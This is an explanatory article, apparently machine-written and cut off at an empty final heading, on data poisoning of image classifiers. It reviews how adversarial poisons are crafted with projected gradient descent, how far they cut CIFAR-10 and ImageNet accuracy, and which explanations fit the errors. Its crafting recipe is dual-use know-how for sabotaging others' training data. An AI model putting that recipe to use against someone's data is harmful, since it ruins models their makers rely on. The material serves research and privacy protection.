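# Adversarially perturbed training data and why models trained on it fail on clean inputs

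## Background: poisoned training data and the competing explanations

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model fails in a way its maker did not intend. In one variety, the poisoner shifts the colour values of each picture in a collection of labelled photographs by an amount that few people would notice. The labels are left unchanged, so someone who checks the collection still finds dogs labelled "dog". A new model trained on these pictures can fit them almost perfectly and still do worse than random guessing on unaltered photographs.

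Below-chance accuracy is more surprising than merely low accuracy, because a model whose answers had nothing to do with the image would score at chance on average if all classes were equally common. A model well below chance must have learned something real about the images and be linking it to the wrong classes. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) argues that the altered images contain genuine features of another class, so their labels are wrong for a network, though not for a human. The main rival explanation is that altered and unaltered images differ so much in the features a network uses that learning from one does not prepare it for the other.

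### How a small change alters a classifier's answer

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Its answers depend on many adjustable numbers called parameters, which training changes step by step to lower the training loss. This loss is high when the classifier gives little probability to the labels in the training set and near zero when it gives them nearly all of it. A model with a low training loss can still fail on new images, so researchers also measure clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test images that the model classifies correctly. This research often uses two public image collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, so random guessing gets one in ten right. ImageNet has over a million larger images in 1,000 classes, so random guessing gets one in a thousand right.

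In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that for each image they tried, they could find a barely visible change that made a neural network misclassify it. In one set of illustrations, the network classified every altered picture as an ostrich. They named such inputs adversarial examples. Separately trained networks, including some trained on different images, also misclassified many of them.

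When a network classifies a photograph as a dog, one can compute for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it slightly would make the answer "cat" more probable. Moving every value a little in that direction, and repeating this a few times, changes the network's answer to "cat", while a person still sees the same dog.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed to any single value. Image files commonly store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so the usual budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most eight levels. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) treats noise of this size as imperceptible, whereas Fowl and colleagues describe even half that budget, 4/255, as almost imperceptible.

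Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear classifier to show how small changes to an input can have a large effect on a model's output. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose there are n input values and the weights have average size m. If every value moves by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by ε·m·n, which can be large even when ε is small if there are enough input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255 the sum can shift by about 96m. Changing 96 values of average weight from 0 to 1 would have the same effect. Deep networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

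### Robust and non-robust features

The arithmetic explains how tiny changes add up, but not what they alter in the input. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that these changes often alter patterns that really predict the class. Everything that follows depends on the paper's definitions.

A feature here is any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as how furry the picture looks or how strongly it shows a faint texture that people wouldn't notice. There are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and f is shifted so that it averages zero. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over natural images is at least some positive number ρ, which means that f tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays at or above some positive γ even when an adversary chooses, for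 each image, the perturbation δ within the budget that makes y·f(x + δ) as small as possible. A non-robust feature is useful on natural images, but such perturbations can push its average below zero, so that it tends to indicate the wrong class.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shape of the ears averages 0.8 and the worst perturbation lowers it by 0.1. This feature is robust. A faint texture that averages 0.3 is non-robust if the worst perturbation lowers it by 0.5, because its average falls below zero, to −0.2.

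Ordinary training does not distinguish robust from non-robust features, since any pattern that predicts the label lowers the loss. On this account, a dog image perturbed towards "cat" keeps its dog ears and muzzle but gains faint patterns that go with cats in natural photographs. The account also suggests that adversarial examples carry over from one network to another because networks trained on similar data learn to use similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example works this way, and they cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of adversarial examples that exploit no useful feature. The network's answer alone therefore does not show whether the perturbed dog image contains real cat features, which has to be tested separately.

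### Who would poison a whole training set

Data poisoning is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack to 2006, when fake network traffic misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms. In another early attack, junk mail padded with words from legitimate messages caused a spam filter to start flagging legitimate mail.

Both were availability attacks, which aim to lower a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs until the model is not worth using. A targeted attack has a narrower aim, such as making the model misidentify one chosen face. A backdoor attack plants a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, that lets the attacker control the model's answer whenever it appears. Huang and colleagues point out that a backdoor leaves performance on clean data intact, so it doesn't help someone who wants to make the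 data worthless. An availability attack is hard to hide from a victim who has clean images to test on.

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists *unlearnable examples*, *delusive attacks*, *generalization attacks* and *perturbative availability poisons* among the synonyms for availability attacks on images. The term "unlearnable examples" usually means that the perturbation is intended as protection.

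Early availability attacks tended to change a few training examples a lot. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* describes a 2012 case in which one optimised point was enough to disrupt the training of a support vector machine, an older and simpler type of classifier. In *Learning to Confuse*, Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) instead changed every image by a small amount. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, credit them with first showing that such an attack is feasible against deep networks.

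One motive for poisoning training data is sabotage. Companies train models on material scraped from strangers, and a rival could plant poisoned examples in it. Tao and colleagues mention an accusation that the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab had poisoned competitors' products, but they treat it as a false rumour and the company denied it, so the example mainly shows that people fear such attacks. The researchers also explain why the usual precautions would not help. Experts who recheck the labels would find nothing to correct, and if every image is perturbed, discarding the suspicious ones would leave no training set.

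Researchers write more about owners who want to spoil their own data for others. Feng and colleagues imagine an organisation that has agreed to release internal data for peer assessment or academic study but does not want the recipients to build a good model from it. Fowl and colleagues describe a social media company that perturbs its users' pictures before publishing them, partly to protect the users' privacy and partly to keep a competitive advantage. Huang and colleagues consider a private person whose selfie must still look good as a profile picture after it is perturbed. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual vocabulary for this use, calling the person who adds the perturbation the protector and the operator of the unwanted system the adversary. The protector is at a disadvantage because the perturbation cannot be changed once the picture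 is published, while the adversary can process the picture in any way it likes.

### The poisoner and the victim

Fowl and colleagues describe the problem as one between a poisoner and a victim. The poisoner can perturb the training data but does not know the victim's architecture, initial parameters or training routine. The victim trains a model from scratch on the perturbed data, and the poisoner is more successful the lower that model's accuracy is on clean inputs.

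The poisoner chooses a perturbation δᵢ within the budget for each training image xᵢ and leaves its label yᵢ unchanged. The victim then looks for the parameters θ that minimise the summed loss on the pairs (xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ). The poisoner wants these parameters to give the highest possible average loss on clean pairs (x, y). The victim's optimisation is therefore nested inside the poisoner's. Nobody can solve this nested problem exactly for neural networks, because a single improvement to the perturbations would require working backwards through the victim's entire training run.

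Adversarial poisoning avoids the nested problem. The poisoner trains a model, called the crafting model, on clean data and freezes it. The poisoner then computes an adversarial example against the crafting model from each training image and puts this example, called an adversarial poison, in the training set under the image's original label. Untargeted poisons move an image away from its own class, in whatever direction raises the crafting model's loss most. Class-targeted poisons move every image of a class towards one chosen other class, for example all dogs towards "cat" and all cats towards "frog". The attack's class map is the list of which class each class is moved towards.

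The poisoner only looks for inputs that an already trained model gets wrong, without considering the victim model that will later be trained on them. It is therefore not obvious why training a different model on those inputs, with their correct labels, should do any harm.

Most experiments let the poisoner perturb the entire training set. This is realistic for a platform that controls everything it publishes, but much less so for a private person. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) notes that in practice only a portion of the data may be protected, and a scraper may also hold clean copies from earlier. Perturbing everything is still the better way to study why the poisons work, because the model then has no clean images to learn from.

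### Fixed poisons and adversarial training

One objection is that researchers have for years trained models on adversarial examples with their original labels to make the models more reliable. This procedure, called adversarial training, appears to use the same kind of data as poisoning does.

Adversarial training recomputes the perturbations as the model changes, whereas a poisoned data set keeps them fixed. Szegedy and colleagues continually refreshed a pool of adversarial examples during training, and Goodfellow and colleagues updated theirs against the current version of the model. Suppose that a faint cat texture appears on the dog images and the model starts to use it as a sign of "dog". In adversarial training, the next perturbations are computed against this changed model. Adding the texture to a dog would now help the model, so the perturbations stop adding it, and the texture loses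 its connection with the label. The model's answers end up stable within the perturbation budget around each image. In a poisoned data set, the texture stays on the same dogs throughout training, so the model can keep using it to predict the label. Tao and colleagues propose adversarial training as a defence against poisoned data.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that the perturbations disrupt training, so the victim model never learns the poisoned set. At least one earlier method was designed to do this. Gradients determine how each training step changes the model's parameters, and Fowl and colleagues describe TensorClog, from 2019, as an attempt to make them vanish. If adversarial poisons worked this way, the training loss on the poisoned images would stay high.

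Huang and colleagues proposed an explanation that sounds similar to failure to fit, but in which training loss is low rather than high. Their error-minimising poison makes an image easier to fit under its own label, so the loss drops almost to zero and the model has little left to learn from the image. A low training loss is therefore evidence against failure to fit, but not against this explanation.

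The feature-mismatch explanation treats natural photographs as a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel patterns. Many researchers have assumed that adversarial examples lie outside that part. If so, a victim model trained only on adversarial examples learns features that clean images lack, which leaves it unprepared to classify clean images. Its errors on them might favour one or two classes, but there would be no reason to expect those errors to follow the attack's class map. New labels would not help either, because the learned features would be useless for classifying clean images under any label.

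According to the mislabelled-features explanation, a dog image perturbed towards "cat" contains real but faint cat features under the label "dog". The victim model learns to associate these features with "dog", so it classifies clean cats that have them as dogs. The explanation predicts that errors will follow the attack's class map in reverse, with cats mistaken for dogs if the attack pushed dogs towards "cat". It also predicts that label correction, which gives each perturbed image the class that the crafting model assigns to it, will restore much of the lost accuracy.

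Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, attribute the failure mainly to how easy the perturbation is to learn. A shortcut is a cue that matches the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. For example, a classifier may recognise cows by the grass they stand on and miss a cow without it. On the shortcut explanation, the model uses the perturbation to identify the label and neglects the features that clean images have. This can happen even if the perturbation contains nothing of another class, so one that points towards the correct class, as an error-minimising poison does, should also do damage. The mislabelled-features explanation gives no reason to expect that.

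| Explanation | What goes wrong | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to fit | The perturbations disrupt training, and the model never learns the poisoned images | High training loss on the poisoned images |
| Feature mismatch | Poisoned and clean images have too few features in common | Errors that do not follow the attack's class map; no gain from label correction |
| Mislabelled features | Poisoned images carry useful features of another class | Errors that follow the attack's class map; a large gain from label correction |
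| Shortcuts | The perturbation is an easy cue for the label, and the model neglects the rest | Damage even when the perturbation points to the correct class |

These explanations can be true together. The cat texture on the poisoned dogs may be both a real feature of cats and the easiest cue for the label "dog". In that case, the two explanations describe the same process, with mislabelled features explaining what the cue contains and shortcuts explaining why the model prefers it. Label correction can still distinguish this case from a shortcut made of arbitrary noise. If every dog carries the same meaningless pattern, changing all their labels to "cat" leaves the pattern as convenient a cue as before, so clean accuracy should stay low. A mismatch can also account for part of the damage while wrong-class features account for the rest. An error-minimising poison and a class-targeted one may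 also damage a model equally for different reasons.

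## Evidence from measured damage: how the poisons are made and how far accuracy falls

### The two-level problem

Two formulas express the poisoner's nested problem. In them, F(x; θ) is the output of a network with parameters θ on an image x, and L is the loss. The first formula, the inner problem, is the victim's training, which turns a set of perturbations δ into trained parameters θ(δ):

θ(δ) minimises Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

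The second, the outer problem, is the poisoner's choice among all perturbations within the budget:

δ maximises the average of L(F(x; θ(δ)), y) over clean pairs (x, y)

Tao and colleagues state the same problem for whole distributions of data. Their poisoner looks for the worst training distribution it can reach without changing a label or moving any input by more than ε.

For simple models such as support vector machines, the inner problem can be solved exactly, and Fowl and colleagues note that much of the early work on poisoning relied on this. Deep networks have no such exact solution, and working backwards through a training run is impractical because the run is so long. Fowl and colleagues train their CIFAR-10 victim models for 100 passes through the training set. With 128 images per update, a common choice, each improvement to the perturbations would require tracing back through about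 39,000 updates.

Earlier researchers tried approximations. Fowl and colleagues mention a 2017 method that followed only a few steps of the victim's training, and its inventors found that it did not work against deep networks. Feng and colleagues had more success by training a second network to produce the perturbations, but their method was slow. Tao and colleagues found that it took 7,412 minutes (about five days) on CIFAR-10, compared with 38.5 minutes for their own version of adversarial poisoning.

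### A frozen model in place of the victim

Fowl and colleagues put their crafting model in the victim's place. For CIFAR-10 they train it for 40 passes through the clean training set, and θ* stands for its frozen parameters. An untargeted poison makes the crafting model's loss on the correct labels as large as possible:

δ maximises Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), yᵢ)

A class-targeted poison makes the loss on a chosen wrong label as small as possible:

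δ minimises Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), g(yᵢ))

Here g is the class map, in which no two classes share a target. The CIFAR-10 classes are numbered 0 to 9, and the map that Fowl and colleagues used adds 3 to each number, wrapping around to 0 after 9. Cat images (3) move towards frogs (6), and frog images move towards trucks (9).

The new problem measures the crafting model's loss on perturbed training images instead of the victim's loss on clean test images.

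Because θ* is fixed, each term of the sum depends on only one perturbation, so the poisoner can work on each image separately. A social media company, for example, could perturb pictures as users upload them. Fowl and colleagues point out that the method of Huang and colleagues requires the whole training set at once, because it alternates between updating a model and updating the perturbations.

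### Projected gradient descent

Fowl and colleagues compute their perturbations with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard way of making adversarial examples. For an untargeted poison, PGD treats each image as follows:

1. Start from a perturbation within the budget, usually a random one.
2. Add the perturbation to the image and compute the crafting model's loss on the correct label.
3. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the image. For each colour value, the sign of the gradient shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.
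4. Move every value of the perturbation by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Cut back any value that now exceeds the budget. This is the "projection" in the method's name.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Steps 4 and 5 together are δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(∇L), −ε, ε), where α is the step size. To make a class-targeted poison, the attacker uses the loss on the target label and moves δ in the direction that lowers it.

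Suppose one colour value in the original image is 120. At ε = 8/255, it can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If the perturbation has reached +7 and the next step adds 2, the projection cuts the resulting +9 back to +8. Taking more steps can therefore help the poisoner find a better perturbation, but it can't move the value outside this range.

Fowl and colleagues take 250 PGD steps. While crafting the poisons, they apply random transformations to each image and backpropagate through them, because victims often train on shifted or mirrored copies of their images. This made little difference. With a related optimiser in place of plain PGD, the poisoned ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 6.17% with the transformations and 6.96% without them.

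The 250 steps for 50,000 images require 12.5 million gradient computations, about as many as 250 passes of ordinary training. Fowl and colleagues report roughly six hours on four graphics processors for a typical CIFAR-10 experiment, and estimate that using a ready-made crafting model and a single start per image would cut this to about an eighth. Adversarial poisoning is fast only compared with methods like that of Feng and colleagues. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports that class-targeted adversarial poisons for CIFAR-10 took about 11 hours to make, while error-minimising poisons took less than half an hour.

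### Damage on CIFAR-10

For the main experiment, Fowl and colleagues used a ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image classifier, to craft the poisons. They perturbed the entire training set and then trained networks of five designs on it from scratch. The table shows the accuracy of these networks on clean inputs, in per cent.

| Training data | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
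|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.24 | 94.56 | 94.68 | 94.90 | 92.31 |
| Untargeted, ε = 4/255 | 52.97 | 40.14 | 41.06 | 42.91 | 33.99 |
| Class-targeted, ε = 4/255 | 28.49 | 23.79 | 23.05 | 20.90 | 20.53 |
| Untargeted, ε = 8/255 | 10.98 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.16 | 6.11 |
| Class-targeted, ε = 8/255 | 7.03 | 7.25 | 7.08 | 6.22 | 7.15 |

The ResNet-18's accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images falls from 94.56% to 6.25%, which is 625 correct answers, while guessing would give about 1,000. At the usual perturbation budget, only the VGG19 trained on untargeted poisons stays above chance. At half that budget, the networks keep much more of their accuracy, and the class-targeted poison is clearly stronger than the untargeted one.

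Fowl and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 models on data poisoned by earlier methods, all at ε = 8/255, and measured accuracy on clean test images. TensorClog, designed to make gradients vanish, left accuracy at 84.24%. A gradient alignment method, designed to make the poisoned images steer training in a harmful direction, reduced it to 53.67%, and the method of Feng and colleagues to 31.10%. Error-minimising poison was the most damaging of the earlier methods, reducing accuracy to 19.85%. Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy by only about four points, so the direction of the perturbation matters.

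The 6.25% figure is closer to a best case than to an average. According to the appendix, untargeted poisons vary a good deal in strength depending on the perturbation from which PGD starts, and the untargeted figures come from one of the better poisoned sets. A platform that holds the clean data could make the same selection by testing several sets before publishing. The 7.25% for the class-targeted poison is the safer figure, since Fowl and colleagues describe that poison as more stable.

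### ImageNet and the crowding hypothesis

The two kinds of poison differ far more on ImageNet. A ResNet-18 trained on clean ImageNet data reaches 66.56% accuracy. Untargeted poisons lower this to 45.07% at ε = 4/255 and 36.63% at 8/255, while class-targeted poisons lower it to 3.57% and 1.45%. In a comparison where the victim models trained for 40 epochs instead of 100, a gradient-alignment attack reduced accuracy to 37.58% and the class-targeted poison reduced it to 1.57%.

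The below-chance result on CIFAR-10 does not carry over to ImageNet, where even 1.45% accuracy is about fourteen times what guessing among 1,000 classes would achieve. A model with 1.45% accuracy is still too inaccurate to be useful.

Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted attacks do worse here because they push images toward only a few classes. An untargeted attack takes whichever direction raises the loss most, and for many different classes this may lead to the same wrong class. If hens, teapots and tractors all receive faint ostrich features, the victim model finds these features under three different labels. These features are then of little use for predicting the label, so the model has to use the rest of the picture, which the poisoner wanted to prevent. Under a class map, ostrich features appear on the images of only one class, so the model can use them to predict that label.

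They observed that untargeted attacks moved images into a relatively small number of classes. They also show a CIFAR-10 attack that spread its images over different classes, and they think this spread is important for success. But they did not vary the spread alone, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. They connect the gap to ImageNet's large number of classes, yet CIFAR-10, with only ten classes, shows a smaller gap of the same kind at ε = 4/255 (40.14% against 23.79%). A large number of classes may therefore widen the gap, but it is not necessary for one.

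If the hypothesis is right, a poison needs to do more than make the crafting model misclassify each image. Its perturbations must also be consistently associated with the labels, so that the victim model benefits from learning them. We would expect this under both the mislabelled-features explanation and the shortcut explanation.

### Protecting fifty faces

In the first two experiments, the poisoner controlled every training image. The face-recognition test by Fowl and colleagues is closer to the situation of a few people who want to keep their own faces out of a system. It follows a set-up that Huang and colleagues designed, using WebFace, a public collection of face photographs.

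Fowl and colleagues set aside 20% of the photographs for testing and chose 50 people at random to protect. They added class-targeted poisons at ε = 8/255, crafted with an existing WebFace model, to these people's training photographs and left the other 10,525 people's photographs clean. They then trained a new recognition model on all the training photographs. It recognised the protected people in 8% of their unperturbed photographs, compared with 16% for the error-minimising poison. They report a clean accuracy of 86%.

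The 86% baseline equals the accuracy that Huang and colleagues reported for the people they left unprotected, so it may come from that experiment rather than from a model trained on clean photographs of the same 50 people. The drop is so large that a somewhat different baseline would hardly change the conclusion.

The damage here is also limited to the protected people, who become hard to recognise, while the model may work perfectly well for everyone else. The test shows that a poison can work when most of the training set is clean, provided that the model is never trained on a clean picture of the protected people. It does not cover people who already have years of unprotected photographs online.

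### Does error-maximising noise work?

Shortly before Fowl and colleagues published their results, Huang and colleagues tested much the same poison, which they called error-maximising noise, as a comparison for their own error-minimising noise. It had little effect when every image had its own perturbation, and the victim model still learned to classify clean images. The model failed when all images of a class shared a single perturbation, but any pattern that appears on every image of a class is an easy cue for the label.

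*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* attributes the disagreement to the number of PGD steps. Huang and colleagues used 20, and Fowl and colleagues used 250. Fowl and colleagues did not test 20 steps, but their measurements at other settings make the explanation plausible. The figures below are percentage accuracies on clean data after training on untargeted poisons at ε = 8/255.

| Attack used for crafting | ResNet-18 | VGG19 | GoogLeNet |
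|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 76.35 | 65.32 | 47.50 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 16.53 | 25.10 | 18.51 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 9.87 | 16.06 | 11.66 |
| PGD, 250 steps | 6.25 | 10.98 | 7.03 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 48.40 | 59.82 | 19.25 |

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every colour value by the full budget in a single step. A ResNet-18 trained on FGSM poison still reaches 76.35% accuracy, compared with 16.53% for the 50-step attack, so a 20-step attack falls somewhere between the two. The 50-step poison already does more damage to a ResNet-18 than the error-minimising poison did in the same paper.

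It is less obvious why so many steps matter. A handful of PGD steps is usually enough to make an undefended network misclassify an image, which is all an ordinary adversarial example requires. A poison works only if another network learns the perturbation during training and relies on it more than on the rest of the image. Further steps keep raising the crafting model's loss after its prediction has changed, which may make the wrong-class pattern stronger or more regular across images. The step counts are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

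The Carlini-Wagner result also suggests that an attack's success against trained networks is a poor guide to its strength as a poison. This attack, a well-known way of fooling trained networks, works on the difference between the network's score for the correct class and its highest score for any other class. As a poison it is much weaker than PGD, leaving a ResNet-18 with 48.40% accuracy on clean inputs. Its effect also varies with the architecture, since a GoogLeNet trained on the same images drops to 19.25%.

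Step count may not fully explain the disagreement. Huang and colleagues tested an untargeted attack, which Fowl and colleagues found to depend on its starting point, so an unlucky set of perturbations could have added to the effect of the low step count. Repeating Huang and colleagues' original experiment with only the number of steps changed would settle the matter. On current evidence, error-maximising noise can work as a poison, but a weakly optimised version often doesn't.

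### Why later measurements differ

Other researchers have since measured adversarial poisons, and all found less damage. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, obtained 11.21% accuracy with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports 19.11% for the class-targeted version, made with Fowl and colleagues' released code. In 2021, Tao and colleagues had reached 15.70% with their own class-targeted poison. The table compares these results, in per cent, for a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255.

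| Measured by | Clean training data | Adversarial poison | Error-minimising poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues | 94.56 | 6.25 (untargeted), 7.25 (class-targeted) | 19.85 |
| Tao and colleagues | 94.62 | 15.70 (class-targeted) | not measured |
| Zhu and colleagues | 94.45 | 11.21 | 24.17 |
| *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* | 91.45 | 19.11 (class-targeted) | 24.82 |

None of the later figures is below 10%. The collapse in accuracy is well established, since every group found that a model that should get more than 90% of images right gets less than 20%. There is less evidence that the model does worse than guessing. This is true of the models that Fowl and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, but it is unlikely to hold for every adversarial poison.

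The groups trained their victim models differently. Fowl and colleagues used 100 passes over the training data and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, in three sudden drops. Zhu and colleagues used 200 passes and lowered the rate gradually from a high starting value of 0.5. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* used 100 passes and lowered the rate gradually from 0.1, and its model trained on clean data was about three points less accurate than the other groups' clean models. The poisons also differ. Tao and colleagues wrote their own attack, while Fowl and colleagues chose a good untargeted set. With so many differences, nobody can say how much each one contributes to the results.

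The victim's choice of data augmentation, the random alteration of images during training, can change clean accuracy by a factor of three. In the tests of *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, the same class-targeted adversarial poison left a clean accuracy of 35.90% without augmentation, 19.11% with ordinary flips and crops, and 11.64% when the victim also used CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another. Augmentation can also change which poison looks stronger. Without it, the error-minimising poison did more damage than the adversarial one, leaving an accuracy of 21.43%, but with flips and crops the adversarial poison did more.

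How far accuracy falls also depends on the victim model's architecture. Zhu and colleagues found that adversarial poisons barely affected a small two-layer fully connected network, which scored 55.78% after training on them and 56.15% after training on clean images. The accuracy of a vision transformer, a modern design quite unlike a ResNet, fell from 90.92% to 24.21%.

Results for older attacks vary similarly between laboratories. Fowl and colleagues measured 31.10% for the method of Feng and colleagues, whereas Tao and colleagues measured 15.76%, both with a ResNet-18 at 8/255. A difference of a few points between two poisons therefore means little unless the same group trained both victim models in the same way. Three of the papers made such a comparison and found adversarial poisons more damaging than error-minimising ones, each time with standard augmentation or a similar training routine.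 This advantage did not hold in the result without augmentation.

### Low accuracy and learning

Researchers also disagree about the ideal result. According to *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, some, including Fowl and colleagues, want accuracy to be as low as possible, while others, including Huang and colleagues, want it to be as close as possible to random guessing because they believe a model should learn nothing from protected data.

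By the second standard, 6.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is a worse result than 10%, because a model well below chance has learned something about the images. In the extreme case, a model that labeled every cat a frog, every frog a truck, and so on through a one-to-one mapping of the classes would score zero, but anyone who knew the mapping could recover the correct labels.

Accuracies well above zero are just as ambiguous. With flips and crops, *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports 19.11% for the class-targeted poison, which pushes images towards another class; 24.82% for the error-minimising poison, which pushes them towards their own class; and 23.92% for synthetic noise that Yu and colleagues designed as an easy cue, without starting from any image. These figures can rank attacks under a given training routine, but a poison full of wrong-class features and one full of meaningless cues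 can produce almost the same accuracy. Telling them apart requires looking at which wrong answers the poisoned models give.

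## Evidence from the errors of poisoned models

### The same training images with and without perturbations

Failure to fit is the easiest of the four explanations to check, because it concerns only the training images. Fowl and colleagues tested their poisoned networks on the CIFAR-10 training set with and without the perturbations. The table gives the networks' percentage accuracy on both versions and, for comparison, on clean test images.

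| Tested on | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training images | 99.95 | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.94 |
| Clean versions of the same images | 10.98 | 6.16 | 6.80 | 7.06 | 6.15 |
| Clean test images | 10.98 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.16 | 6.11 |

The ResNet-18 correctly classifies all but about five of the 50,000 poisoned images it was trained on, so the perturbations did not stop it from learning the training set. When the perturbations are removed from the same images, it correctly classifies only about 3,080 of them.

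The figures also rule out ordinary overfitting. A model that overfits memorises details of its training photographs, so it does much better on them than on new ones. The poisoned ResNet-18 went through the training set 100 times, yet its accuracy is no higher on the clean versions of those photographs (6.16%) than on new ones (6.25%). Its answers depend on the perturbation and hardly at all on the underlying photograph.

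Fowl and colleagues remark that clean images are adversarial examples for the poisoned model. Let x be a clean dog photograph and x + δ its poisoned version. The crafting model classifies x correctly but misclassifies x + δ, while the victim model does the reverse. The two images differ by at most eight levels in each colour value, so x is an adversarial example for the victim model just as x + δ is for the crafting model. Nobody had to search for an input that fools the victim model, however, because ordinary photographs already do.

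This describes the failure but doesn't explain it, because either feature mismatch or a shortcut could produce the same numbers. The team's early abstract, from the workshop version *Adversarial Examples Make Stronger Poisons* (Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021), was consistent with both explanations. It describes adversarial and clean examples as fundamentally different to a network, so that learning from one is useless for classifying the other, and then describes adversarial examples as containing useful content from the wrong classes. The two claims are compatible only if "useless" means useless under the original labels, a qualification that the later version's abstract adds.

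### What random noise rules out

A ResNet-18 trained on images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations still reached 90.52% accuracy on clean images. Fowl and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial poisons do more than move images away from natural ones, since random noise should otherwise do the same damage.

The control is weaker than it looks, because equal changes to the pixels do not produce equal changes inside a network. In the linear classifier from the background section, with n input values and weights of average size m, an adversarial perturbation shifts the sum by ε·m·n, or about 96m for a CIFAR-10 image. A perturbation with random signs typically shifts it by only about ε·m·√n, or 1.7m, when the weights are of similar size, because most of the contributions cancel.

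Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured the effect in a deep network. They compared the features that a network computes at layer l from a perturbed image x′ and from the clean image x:

E_l = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

Here f_l(x) is the list of numbers that layer l produces. In Inception v3, an image classifier, the average of this relative change over 30 ImageNet images grew from layer to layer for adversarial perturbations, and at the top it was far larger than for random noise. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) describes the same growth and adds that adversarial images produce activity in parts of the feature maps where the picture shows nothing relevant.

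A defender of the feature-mismatch explanation can therefore reply that random noise barely tests it. A fairer control would move the deep features as far as an adversarial poison does, but without pushing images towards another class. Fowl and colleagues tested something close to this, a "feature explosion" poison that makes the crafting model's feature vectors as long as possible. A ResNet-18 trained on it kept 83.26% accuracy, and the other four architectures kept between 78% and 83%. The poison therefore does more damage than random noise, but far less than an ordinary adversarial poison. However, they do not report how far the features moved, and a perturbation that greatly changes the crafting model's features may not do the same to a victim model trained from scratch. The result is evidence against feature mismatch as the main cause, but does not rule it out.

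Random noise is harmless only when each image has its own pattern. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) drew one random pattern per class and added it to every image of that class, within the same perturbation budget. A ResNet-18 trained on these images scored 10.03% on clean ones, almost exactly chance. The patterns contained no features of other classes, so accuracy can collapse without them. A consistent link between pattern and label is enough, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

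### Which classes the victim confuses

Per-class random noise and adversarial poisons both ruin accuracy, but they should lead to different mistakes. To see which mistakes adversarial poisons cause, Fowl and colleagues trained a network on class-targeted poisons, where each image's target class was its own class number plus 3.

In CIFAR-10, class 5 is dogs and class 8 is ships. The attack adds faint ship features to the dog photographs, which keep the label "dog". If the mislabelled-features explanation is right, the poisoned model should classify clean ships as dogs and, in general, assign clean images of class i + 3 to class i.

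Fowl and colleagues plotted two heatmaps, grids shaded to show how often a model gives each answer for each class. One shows the crafting model's answers on the poisoned images, and the other shows the victim's answers on clean test images. The same pairs of classes stand out in both, but with the direction reversed. If the crafting model often labels poisoned images of class A as class B, the victim often labels clean images of class B as class A. Fowl and colleagues say the victim's predictions closely mimic the attack, which is true of the pairs but could mislead a reader about the direction.

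Visual resemblance does not easily explain this pattern. Undefended classifiers tend to confuse similar things, such as cats and dogs, whereas the class map links dogs with ships and frogs with trucks only because of how the classes are numbered. Feature mismatch does not explain why the errors would follow an arbitrary numbering.

The clean test images contain no perturbations, so a model that had learned to recognise only an artificial pattern would not detect that pattern in them. The victim model labels clean images of ships "dog", so ordinary photographs of ships must contain something it learned to associate with dogs.

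It is less obvious why the model makes so little use of the hull and the water, since the training set contained 5,000 photographs of ships labelled "ship". The attack had pushed those photographs towards automobiles (class 1). During training, the visible shape of a ship therefore appeared with the label "ship", while the faint ship features appeared with the label "dog". A clean photograph of a ship contains both the shape and the faint features, and the model relies mostly on the faint features, which the shortcut explanation accounts for.

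### How a model does worse than guessing

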